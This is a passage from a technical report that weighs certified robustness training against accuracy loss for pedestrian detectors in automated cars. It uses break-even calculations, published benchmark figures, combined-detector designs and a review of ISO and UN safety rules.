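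Let s stand for the standard, conventionally trained network and c for the certified one. The certified network misses fewer people overall when:

q · (f_s − f_c) > (1 − q) · (m_c − m_s)

The left side is the share of misses that certified training prevents under attack, and the right side is the share that it adds the rest of the time. Solving for q gives the break-even rule:

q > (m_c − m_s) / [(m_c − m_s) + (f_s − f_c)]

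The rule applies only if f_s is greater than f_c. If the certified network has a higher clean miss rate and is no better under attack, it is worse at every q.

Ordinary sensor noise adds little to q because, although it may stay inside the perturbation set, it is very unlikely to match the worst case, which an attacker has to search for. Fog and darkness usually fall outside the set, so they count towards m. An engineer should therefore measure m in the mix of weather and light the car will drive in.

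### An illustration with CIFAR-10

No published results give these four miss rates for a pedestrian detector, so the following example uses CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 2/255 and counts every wrong label as a miss. It illustrates the rule and is not an estimate of how detectors perform on roads.

The conventional network has a clean accuracy of 91.27%, so m_s = 0.087. The AD-CERT network's clean accuracy is 79.21%, so m_c = 0.208. Its certified accuracy of 65.08% means that f_c is at most 0.349. If an attack can fool the conventional network on every image, f_s = 1. The break-even point is then:

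0.1206 / (0.1206 + 0.6508) = 0.156

At q = 10%, the conventional network makes about 179 mistakes per 1,000 images and the certified one 222. At q = 20%, the figures are 270 and 236.

The same calculation gives very different results for other tasks. The table uses AD-CERT throughout and keeps f_s = 1.

| Task and ε | Clean accuracy lost, in points | Certified accuracy | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
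| Handwritten digits, 0.1 | 0.25 | 98.53% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 0.65 | 93.98% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12.06 | 65.08% | 16% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 7.90 | 28.19% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 37.58 | 35.84% | 51% |

A small risk of attack justifies certified training when the training barely reduces accuracy. For perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, however, attackers would have to alter more than half of all images for the guarantee to outweigh the lost accuracy.

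The assumption that f_s = 1 favours the certified network. Melis and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher, using only unaltered images. It reached 89.89% clean accuracy and withstood attacks at 2/255 on 30.72% of images. Some of that resistance probably came from the teacher, but if a conventional network were as resistant at the same clean accuracy, the break-even point would rise from 16% to 24%. At 8/255, a network trained in the same way withstood attacks on only 0.52% of images, so the assumption is nearly correct for attacks of that size.

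The verifier's unfinished proofs affect the break-even point much less. If the AD-CERT network's true worst-case accuracy were as high as its accuracy under known attacks (68.39%), the break-even point would fall only from 15.6% to 15.0%.

Attackers might also leave a certified car alone because they expect to fail. If nobody attacked it, its overall miss rate would be m_c, and the conventional network would have a higher miss rate once attackers altered more than 13% of its images. The benefit of deterrence is limited because the certified network would make most of its mistakes even without attacks.

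The timing of attacks could matter more. The rule counts all misses equally, but an attacker can choose a moment when the car is close to someone and moving fast. If a miss under attack were ten times as likely to kill as an ordinary miss, the break-even point would fall to 1.8%.

A manufacturer can also turn the rule around and ask how much recall it can afford to lose. The largest acceptable increase in the clean miss rate is:

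m_c − m_s < [q / (1 − q)] · (f_s − f_c)

If attackers altered the images in one out of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and certified training prevented 65% of the resulting misses, it would reduce total misses only if it caused fewer than 6.5 new ones per 100,000 encounters. The accuracy losses on CIFAR-10 are more than a thousand times larger than that. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often such attacks occur in road traffic.

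### Against an adversarially trained network

The guarantee is harder to justify when the alternative is adversarial training. The adversarially trained teacher that Melis and colleagues used at 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 88.67% and withstood known attacks on 72.41% of images. If those attacks found every weakness, the teacher's worst-case miss rate is 27.6%, while the certified student's is at least 31.6%. The student is then worse with or without an attack, so it is not the better choice at any value of q.

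The case for the certified network depends on attacks nobody has discovered. They would have to lower the teacher's accuracy by more than another 7.33 percentage points before the student's proved 65.08% became the better worst case. If the student's true worst-case accuracy is as high as 68.39%, a further drop of just over 4 points would be enough. The next table shows how the break-even point changes as a hypothetical stronger attack lowers the teacher's accuracy, holding the student at its proved figure.

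| Teacher's accuracy under the stronger attack | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| 65.08% or higher | None: the certified network is worse at every q |
| 60% | 65% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 0% | 13% |

Even if an attack defeated the teacher completely, attackers would have to use it in about one encounter in eight.

Networks with both attack results and proofs give some idea of how much known attacks overlook. In the experiments where Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST in the same way, the share of images that withstood attacks exceeded the proved share by these amounts:

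| Task and ε | AD-CERT | CC-DIST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 3.2 points | 10.2 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 3.0 points | 9.1 points |

Accuracy under attack cannot fall below the share of inputs proved robust, so the known attacks found most or all of the weaknesses in these networks. If those attacks had missed 10.2 points on the teacher too, the break-even point would be 77%.

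That comparison may make adversarial training look better than it is, because all the networks in the table had certified training, which makes a network easier to analyse and perhaps easier to attack thoroughly. The verifier proved almost nothing about the teacher itself, so nobody can rule out undiscovered weaknesses in it.

On handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, the certified AD-CERT student did have higher worst-case accuracy than its teacher. It was proven robust on 93.98% of images, while known attacks had already reduced the teacher's accuracy to 93.83%. However, the student's clean accuracy was 0.58 points lower, so a worst-case advantage of 0.15 points would outweigh this loss only if q exceeded 79%. Using the student's accuracy under attack, 94.64%, instead of its certified accuracy lowers that threshold to 42%.

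Mao and colleagues also found that, at large radii, some certified networks withstood more attacks than networks trained with PGD, both on digits and on CIFAR-10, where the margin was 0.18 points. But the best adversarial training methods still did better than the best certified ones. The advantage could therefore disappear if a manufacturer compared the certified network with one trained by a better adversarial method.

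The rule can also help engineers choose between two certified networks. At 2/255, the CC-DIST network in the shared experiment had 81.04% clean and 59.80% certified accuracy, and the AD-CERT network had 79.21% and 65.20%. If only certified predictions count as correct under attack, AD-CERT would be better only if q exceeded 25%. Researchers usually rank methods by certified accuracy, which amounts to assuming that every image is under attack.

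### From single images to encounters

A pedestrian detector examines the same person repeatedly as the car approaches. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the requirements such a detector would have to meet in SMIRK, a demonstration system for pedestrian emergency braking that runs in a simulator. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" rejects images that look too different from the training data. If the image passes and the detector has found a pedestrian, the car brakes.

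The main requirements for the camera's detector are:

- It identifies pedestrians with at least 93% accuracy within 80 metres.
- It misses no more than 7% of them within 50 metres.
- It raises false alarms in no more than 0.1% of images.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive images, taken at ten per second, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres more than once.

The limit on misses alone could rule out a certified detector. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, certified training multiplied the error rate by 2.4. If it increased the pedestrian miss rate by the same factor, a certified detector could meet the 7% limit only if its conventional counterpart missed fewer than 3% of pedestrians.

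The requirement for sequences is stricter, especially if the detector keeps missing the same pedestrians. Suppose it misses 7% of pedestrians in each image, independently from one image to the next. The chance of two or more misses in five images is then 4.2%, so the detector fails the 99% requirement. To pass, it would need to miss no more than about 3.3% per image. If it instead misses the same 7% of pedestrians in every image, it fails in 7% of sequences and would have to reduce those misses to 1%.

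The difference grows over longer periods. At SMIRK's maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds and takes 40 images. Suppose it has ten images in which to detect a pedestrian before it must brake, and that one detection is enough. The next table compares a conventional detector that misses 7% of pedestrians per image with a certified one that misses 19%, a 12-point loss taken from CIFAR-10. Each row assumes a different chance that a miss in one image leads to a miss in the next, and the middle columns give the chance of missing a pedestrian in all ten. The last column applies the break-even rule to whole encounters, assuming that an attacker alters all ten images and that certified training lowers the worst-case miss rate by 65 points, as before.

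| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Conventional | Certified | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as after a detection (independent) | 3 in a trillion | 6 in 100 million | 1 in 11 million |
| 50% | 0.014% | 0.037% | 0.036% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| 100% (misses last) | 7% | 19% | 16% |

If misses were independent from one image to the next, the certified detector's much higher miss rate would hardly matter, and even very rare attacks could justify the guarantee. If an object missed once was always missed again, repeated images would not help, and the result would be the same as for single photographs.

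The guarantee might also become more valuable over several images. To hide a pedestrian from the certified detector, an attacker would have to succeed in ten consecutive images. If each success were independent, the chance of doing so would be at most 0.349 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100,000. The difference between the worst-case miss rates would rise from 0.65 to almost 1, which lowers the break-even points in the table by about a third. Persistence changes those points far more, by a factor of more than a million.

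Real detectors probably fall between these extremes. A pedestrian's clothing and the light hardly change in a tenth of a second, so whatever caused one miss is likely to cause another. The certified robot that followed people repeatedly had trouble in the same kinds of places, such as a narrow hallway, which suggests that at least some of its errors lasted. But nobody has measured how long misses last for a certified pedestrian detector. Researchers could do so by counting how many frames in a row each detector misses the same person in recorded video.

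Shorter runs of misses can also cause harm by delaying braking. A car travelling at 70 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop. If it detects a pedestrian five images later than it should, it brakes almost 10 metres too late and hits them at about 45 km/h. If misses are independent, raising the miss rate from 7% to 19% delays the first detection by an average of only 0.3 metres at this speed. But if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a run of misses lasts ten images on average, or one second.

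SMIRK's requirements are a useful example but not a general safety limit. Borg and colleagues reused the 93% figure from an example in a published guide to safety cases and then checked that it suited their system. They also restricted SMIRK to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is standing or moving upright. A certified detector that met these requirements could still be unsafe in a city.

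### Other sensors and false braking

A second sensor reduces the harm from missed detections, but it doesn't necessarily change the break-even point. Suppose the car brakes when either the camera or a second sensor detects a pedestrian, and the second sensor independently misses 2% of pedestrians. Both would miss 0.14% of pedestrians with the conventional camera network (2% of 7%) and 0.38% with the certified one. The second sensor reduces both the additional misses from the certified network and the misses that the guarantee prevents by a factor of 50, so q stays at 16%.

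In SMIRK, by contrast, the car brakes only if the radar and camera both detect something. This prevents some false alarms, but the radar cannot make up for a pedestrian the camera misses. If the radar missed 2% of pedestrians, the system would miss 8.9% with the conventional detector and 20.6% with the certified one.

The break-even point changes when the sensors fail together. A small child partly hidden by a parked car may be hard for every sensor to detect. If the second sensor missed 20% of the people whom only the certified camera network misses, but still only 2% of those whom an attacker hides from the camera, the break-even point would rise to 65%. If an attacker could also disable the second sensor, the break-even point would fall to about 0.4%. An engineer therefore needs to know which pedestrians the certified detector misses and whether the other sensors detect them.

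The other hazard is false braking, or "ghost braking", when the car stops for no reason. Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as more severe but often controllable, because the driver can brake. Ghost braking can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to prevent it. These ratings apply to a driver-assistance system, whereas in a driverless car nobody could correct either error.

To include false braking in the rule, let g be the number of ghost stops per encounter, counting those on the empty road in between, and let k be the harm from one ghost stop relative to one miss:

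q > [(m_c − m_s) + k · (g_c − g_s)] / [(m_c − m_s) + (f_s − f_c)]

Suppose engineers lower the certified detector's confidence threshold until it misses no more people than the conventional one. If this adds one ghost stop per 100 encounters, each a tenth as harmful as a miss, and f_s − f_c stays at 0.65, the break-even point is about 0.15%. Certified training would look much better on these figures, but a detector may not be able to recover that much recall with so few false alarms. The formula also leaves out attacks that make a detector report a pedestrian who isn't there, and a certificate that covered those would have additional value.

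Choosing k is partly a judgement about which errors are acceptable. SMIRK's developers had to make this judgement when they wrote the formula for selecting among trained networks. Borg and colleagues advise that the whole team agree on it.

### What the safety standards ask for

None of the main automotive safety standards appears to require local robustness certificates. They mostly require a manufacturer to show that the remaining risk is reasonable, which leaves the comparison between m and f to the manufacturer.

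ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, as when a detector fails to recognise someone. Engineers look for situations that trigger such failures, test the system in them and change it if the risk is too high. According to Borg and colleagues, who used a draft of the standard, it covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks. An engineer who followed it could therefore leave attacks out of q, and the certified network would then have almost no benefit to offset its lower recall.

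SMIRK's own robustness requirements follow the same approach. The detector has to work in every situation within its permitted conditions, and for upright pedestrians of any pose, size and appearance. None of the requirements mentions small changes to pixel values.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) lists redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) among the measures it recommends.

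A certificate could still be part of such an argument. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains, ISO/PAS 8800 recommends that engineers derive requirements for the AI system from its intended functions, expected inputs, hazard analysis, and failures seen in operation. If the hazard analysis showed that small perturbations were a serious hazard, engineers could set a target for certified accuracy. They would need a separate target for recall.

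Setting either target is difficult. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for its parts, and argues that no one has done this for cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over. The calculations for SMIRK show why the translation is hard, since a miss rate of 7% per image could mean missing almost no pedestrians or 7% of them.

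According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, the American standard UL 4600 explicitly identifies vulnerability to adversarial examples as a challenge and requires rigorous justification for safety claims. A certificate could form part of that justification, as could attack tests or evidence that an attacker cannot reach the camera's signal.

Only ISO/IEC 24029-2 deals mainly with proofs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) describes it as a methodology for choosing, applying and managing formal methods that prove a neural network's robustness. It applies to neural networks in general. The automotive standards leave the question of whether a car needs such proofs to the manufacturer's safety argument.

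### What the UN rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. They must also have their procedures for managing safety audited, test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor them after sale.

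The rules come in two legal forms because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 lets each participating country decide how to bring the rules into its own law. UN Regulation No. 185 applies under a separate treaty and is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

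Both versions rely on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that they don't prescribe fixed test procedures. They cover systems that take over the whole driving task, at least in some conditions, so they don't apply to a driver-assistance system like SMIRK. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft global regulation sets no numerical performance requirements and mandates no particular technology. The draft requires the system to detect relevant objects and not to cause collisions, but it sets no minimum recall for pedestrians and no radius ε.

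A manufacturer may therefore include certificates in its safety case but doesn't have to. The comparison with a human driver could favor or count against certified training. A competent driver would see a pedestrian on a clear day, so a certified detector with low recall might fail it. But the same driver would not be misled by a change of 2/255, so a conventional detector that such a change could defeat might also fail if attacks were a realistic danger.

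Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, because otherwise the manufacturer alone would decide whether its system is safe enough. In its December 2024 survey, 79% of American adults supported a "vision test" to show that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver. Such a test would measure recall, and a certified detector's proofs would not count towards its result.

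Monitoring cars after sale could supply some of the numbers that the break-even rule needs. Consumer Reports asks manufacturers to report how far their cars have driven as well as how often they crash, since crash counts alone are a poor measure of risk. To estimate m, manufacturers would also have to count the pedestrians that a car passed safely and those it noticed late. Estimating q would be harder, because a faint attack might look like an ordinary miss unless the car had saved the original images.

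Regulators may add more specific tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, the group responsible for the new rules expects to draft at least two rounds of amendments by January 2029. A separate UN group on emergency braking met in Tokyo in November 2026 and agreed to prioritize night-time pedestrian tests. Its planned rules would take effect in September 2028, with transition periods of two to three years. The usual certificates don't cover darkness, so a certified detector would have to pass these tests on its ordinary recall.

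## Can a vehicle get the guarantee without the accuracy loss?

No published method gives a pedestrian detector a robustness guarantee without a drawback, but several avoid much of the accuracy loss. Engineers can pair a certified network with an accurate one, restrict the guarantee to the most harmful mistakes, verify a conventionally trained network over a narrower set of input changes, or get certificates from random noise or the network's design. Most of these methods provide a more limited guarantee. The most promising one for a car adds a second detector that can report more objects but can't remove any that the first one found. This doesn't reduce recall, but it may make the car brake unnecessarily.

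### Choosing between two networks

Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, combined a large conventional network with a smaller certified one. A selector assigns each image x to one of the two:

output(x) = select(x) · certified(x) + (1 − select(x)) · accurate(x)

Here select(x) is either 1 or 0. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the combination reached 90.1% clean and 27.5% certified accuracy. It mislabels about 99 of every 1,000 unaltered images, compared with 208 for the AD-CERT network. However, a verifier can certify only 275 of its answers, compared with 651 for the AD-CERT network.

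The guarantee depends on how the selector works. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a selector can produce false certificates if it tries the networks in order and uses the first answer that comes with a proof. This can happen even when each network's own certificates are valid.

Suppose network A comes first and network B second. On the original image, A outputs "lamp post" without a proof and B outputs "pedestrian" with one, so the system reports a certified pedestrian. An attacker alters the image slightly, moving it further from A's decision boundary. A now outputs "lamp post" with a proof, so the system reports a certified lamp post. The system's answer changed because it switched from B to A, even though both networks gave the same answers as before.

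This weakness is easy to exploit. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, Mangal, Wang and colleagues found successful attacks on up to 88% of the images that such a system had certified as correct. One system's claimed certified accuracy was 97%, but it labelled only 11% of images correctly under attack.

The remedy is to certify the selector too. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) explains that a proof must show both that every image in the perturbation set goes to the certified network and that this network gives them all the same answer. The paper presents such a system for ImageNet, built with randomized smoothing, so the guarantees are probabilistic. The selector uses the certified network when that network's output has low entropy, meaning that it puts most of the probability on one class.

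Raising the entropy threshold sends more images to the certified network. The table gives certified accuracy for changes of size 1, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value in the image. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by about two-thirds of an 8-bit step. The last column applies the break-even rule from the previous section, assuming that attacks always fool the accurate network.

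| Entropy threshold | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4% | 0% | – |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 75.4% | 35.8% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% | 27% |
| 1.0 (certified network only) | 57.2% | 42.2% | 38% |

The first 28.2 points of certified accuracy reduce clean accuracy by only 3.4 points, while the remaining 14 reduce it by another 22.8. A selector therefore provides the guarantee with much less accuracy loss, but it protects the images on which the certified network is already confident. An image of a distant or partly hidden pedestrian would probably go to the accurate network, without any protection. The break-even points are based on attacks hitting images at random, so they are too low if an attacker can wait for an unprotected pedestrian.

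Voting also gives valid certificates. If more than half of the networks are certified for "pedestrian" at the same radius, their answers can't change within that radius, so "pedestrian" keeps its majority. But voting recovers little clean accuracy, because the certified networks can outvote an accurate one. The certified networks also tend to fail on the same images, as Mao and colleagues found with handwritten digits.

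### A second detector that can only add detections

Detectors can be combined more simply, because the car can react to every box that either network reports. Suppose a conventional detector misses 7% of pedestrians in ordinary images and all of them under attack, while a certified one misses 19% in ordinary images and at most 35% under attack. A car that uses both misses at most 7% in ordinary images and at most 35% under attack.

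The certified detector's proofs still hold, since the conventional detector cannot remove a certified box. The software would have to keep the two detectors' boxes in separate lists, because non-maximum suppression across both lists could delete a certified box.

Using both detectors increases false braking because the car reacts to false alarms from either one. An attacker can also still cause false braking by making the conventional detector report a pedestrian who isn't there. If the second detector added one false stop per 1,000 encounters, each a tenth as harmful as a miss, the combination would be worthwhile under the break-even rule if attackers altered more than about one encounter in 6,500.

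Nobody appears to have tested this with a certified camera detector. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar arrangement in which the second detector is a geometric algorithm that finds obstacles in LiDAR readings. If the algorithm finds an obstacle that the main software missed and the car could hit, the car brakes. The algorithm doesn't classify obstacles, because the car has to avoid them whatever they are.

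The algorithm compares neighbouring laser beams, starting from the ground. It detects an obstacle if at least two beams hit it, or if one beam does and the slope up from the last point on the ground is steep enough. From this rule, Bansal and colleagues calculated the distance at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. That distance, less a safety margin, is the stopping distance D in their formula for the highest safe speed:

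v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's deceleration and L is the delay before it brakes. For the back of a car in the simulator, D is about 21 metres. With a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the maximum safe speed is 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The check's slowest measured steps add up to 48 milliseconds, but that delay would lower the maximum safe speed by only about 1 km/h.

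The researchers then deleted the obstacle from the main software's output in simulation. Below the speed limit, the car avoided collisions as reliably as one that braked from the start. They also tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, containing 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected each by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, leaving no real misses.

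The guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. The analysis also leaves out the later steps that group points and filter out false alarms. Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a motivation, but their check might not have prevented it, because the main software had detected Elaine Herzberg and failed to predict her path.

### Protecting against the costliest mistakes

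Certified training usually treats all mistakes alike. Zhang and Evans (2018), in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, gave each kind of mistake its own cost. To the ordinary loss, they added a robustness penalty for each image, which for an image of class j is:

penalty = ln(1 + Σ over k of C_jk · e^(−J_jk))

C_jk is the cost of mistaking class j for class k. J_jk is a lower bound on the score for j minus the score for k across the perturbation set.

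Suppose the bound for "pedestrian" over "background" is −0.1, like the IBP margin in the toy network. At a cost of 1, the penalty is 0.744, the same as the toy network's IBP loss. At a cost of 10, it is 2.49, so raising this bound becomes a higher priority in training. If mistaking background for a pedestrian has a cost of 0, the network doesn't have to be robust on background images, so its weights are less constrained.

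The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The last two columns show the share of relevant test images for which the proof failed. The network trained to resist every mistake had a clean accuracy of 68.2%.

| Mistake to prevent | Clean accuracy, cost-sensitive | Unproved, trained against every mistake | Unproved, cost-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog as anything else | 69.3% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
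| Any vehicle as an animal | 72.4% | 12.1% | 8.0% |
| Anything else as a ship | 75.2% | 9.4% | 3.1% |
| Cat as an aeroplane | 71.4% | 9.3% | 2.6% |

Clean accuracy and the chosen guarantee both improved in every case, but the best of these networks is still 16 points less accurate than the conventional one in CTBENCH. The networks are small and use an older training method, and Zhang and Evans describe their technique as limited to toy models. MTL-IBP and AD-CERT reach higher clean accuracy at this radius while protecting against every mistake, so adding costs to one of their losses would be a natural next experiment.

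Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, applied the same idea to larger networks. In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on how often the network gives each answer under noise:

radius = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_top) − Φ⁻¹(p_rival)]

Here σ is the noise level, p_top and p_rival are the shares of noisy copies that receive the top answer and a rival answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5 and the network outputs "pedestrian" for 60% of copies, "cyclist" for 35% and "background" for 5%. The ordinary radius compares the top two answers and is 0.16. But a car should brake for a cyclist too, so the dangerous mistake is "background". The radius against that mistake is 0.47, nearly three times as large, and requires no retraining.

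Training for these selected radii helps further. On one CIFAR-10 task, ordinary noise training gave 65.4% overall accuracy and certified 22.3% of images in the sensitive class at a radius of 0.5. Cost-sensitive training raised these figures to 67.5% and 54.8%.

Their skin-lesion experiment is closer to the pedestrian problem, because malignant lesions are rare and missing one is dangerous. The researchers made a missed malignant lesion ten times as costly as a false alarm. These are results for four smoothed classifiers:

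| Training | Overall accuracy | Precision | Recall | Certified share of malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothMix | 83.1% | 40.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary noise training | 82.9% | 51.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| MACER | 82.7% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 21.1% |
| Cost-sensitive | 83.2% | 52.0% | 41.3% | 34.4% |

Overall accuracy is almost identical, yet SmoothMix misses more than 99% of malignant lesions. This is direct evidence that a certified classifier's average accuracy can hide a severe drop on a rare class, and that the choice of training loss can recover some of that accuracy.

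The experiment doesn't show how much recall the best version lost compared with a conventional network, because the figures for the conventional network are inconsistent with the other results. Xin and colleagues report that it had 3.4% precision and 39.3% recall. The other results imply that about 17% of the lesions were malignant, so at 39.3% recall, precision would be above 7% even if the network flagged every benign lesion.

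### A different radius for each image

Training can also require less robustness on difficult images. In *Adaptive Certified Training*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2023) introduce ACERT, which calculates the largest radius at which IBP can currently certify each image, up to a maximum, and trains at that radius. In the toy network, the IBP bound on the margin is 0.3 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.075. ACERT would therefore train on this image at 0.075 instead of 0.1 and recalculate the radius as the weights changed.

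If the network mislabels an image, the image's radius is zero and ACERT mainly trains the network to label it correctly. ACERT would therefore treat a distant pedestrian that the network cannot yet recognise in much the same way as conventional training does. That should help recall, but the network's predictions for that pedestrian may never have a useful guarantee.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with a maximum radius of 8.8/255. The average certified radius is in 8-bit steps and counts mislabelled images as zero.

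| Training | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 91.84% | practically 0 |
| IBP | 48.94% | 3.6 |
| IBP mixed with the ordinary loss | 62.84% | 3.6 |
| ACERT mixed with the ordinary loss | 64.63% | 3.6 |

Most of the gain over plain IBP comes from mixing in the ordinary loss, and the adaptive radius adds less than two points. The adaptive radius helps more when engineers require higher clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy, the average radius is about 1.6 steps with ACERT and 0.8 with mixed IBP. Each training step with ACERT takes about 3.3 times as long as with IBP. The most balanced network is still 27 points less accurate than the conventional one.

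### Proving a conventionally trained steering network

Engineers can avoid certified training altogether if the perturbation set is narrow enough for a verifier to handle a conventionally trained network. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for steering in CARLA, a driving simulator. They recorded pairs of images from identical positions, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. The perturbation set contains every blend of the two:

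x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

Every pixel can change a lot, but one number, s, determines all the changes. The verifier split the range of s into 16 pieces and bounded the steering command on each, which took a few minutes for each network and condition. Yang, Laurel and colleagues narrowed their rotation intervals in the same way, but they also needed certified training.

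The simulated car drove at 32 km/h and could drift 0.67 metres before leaving its lane. The researchers calculated that a steady steering error of 0.84° would carry it that far in 1.85 seconds. They counted a network as certified if no combination of blends could push its average steering change along the route above 0.84°.

| Road | Training conditions | ReLUs | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
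| Highway | Clear only | 5,152 | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway | All four | 15,456 | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
| City road | Clear only | 50,944 | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| City road | All four | 101,888 | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

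The proofs agreed with the driving tests in ten of twelve cases. In the other two, the proof failed because it had to cover fog or darkness whose strength varies from place to place, while the strength was constant in each drive. Ghalan and colleagues found varying patterns that pushed the average steering change about 20% beyond the limit, so loose bounds did not cause these failures.

This is the only study here with proofs about fog and darkness, which the usual certificates exclude, but its certificate doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane. The average covers the whole route, so a later drift to the right can cancel a long drift to the left. The verifier also checked only one image every 1.6 seconds, and a steady error at the limit takes the car out of its lane in 1.85 seconds.

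Ghalan and colleagues' claim to have found failures between the test conditions is also weak. With the clear-trained network on the city road, the average steering change in fog was 69% of the limit at full strength and 101% at 41% strength. In low sun it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 60%. They use the intermediate values to explain why the car left its lane, but it did so at full strength, where the calculated change was within the limit. The problem therefore seems not to show up in the average. They have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths. A blend of a daylight image and a night image may also look quite unlike dusk.

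Some accuracy was lost even without certified training, because the verifier needs a small network. The researchers trained a larger network with about 107,000 ReLUs, then trained smaller ones to imitate it. In fog on the city road, the vehicle strayed at most 0.51 metres from the centre of the lane with the larger network and 0.59 metres with the smaller one. In low sun, it strayed the full 0.67 metres allowed with the smaller network. Another 16 small networks all failed a stricter driving test on that road. Deeper networks are also harder to verify, since their bounds were 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of neurons.

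A pedestrian version would need matching clear and foggy images of the same people, and proof that at least one box stays on each person in every blend of the two images. The brightness proofs by Brückner and colleagues suggest that this is possible for small detectors and one object at a time.

### Certificates from noise or from the network's design

Randomized smoothing can also work with an unchanged conventional network if a denoiser first removes most of the noise from each copy, as in the YOLOv3 experiment. Xin and colleagues note that recent classifiers use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, as denoisers. A better denoiser should reduce the accuracy loss, but it cannot restore details that the noise has destroyed.

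The guarantee remains probabilistic, and running the network on many copies takes time. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares smoothing with a network whose Lipschitz constant has a built-in limit. Both had to label every pixel in street scenes of 1024 × 1024 pixels from the Cityscapes dataset. At a radius of 0.1, the results were:

| Method | Certified pixels | Network runs per image | Time per image |
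|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Lipschitz constant | 81.8% | 1 | about 0.1 seconds |
| Randomized smoothing | 53.5% | 60 | 59.8 seconds |

At about 0.1 seconds per image, the check can run ten times a second on one camera, and the guarantee is deterministic. But the radius is extremely small. An attacker who altered every pixel value by two 8-bit steps would make a total change about 139 times the radius. The certificate is more useful against changes to a few pixels, since it would cover a change of 25 steps in a single value. The figures also average over all pixels, so they don't show how many certified pixels belong to people.

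Networks of this kind were long too small for difficult tasks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet. Their layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so they cannot enlarge a change in the input. The network combines information from different parts of the image by shifting values to neighbouring positions, which doesn't enlarge a change either.

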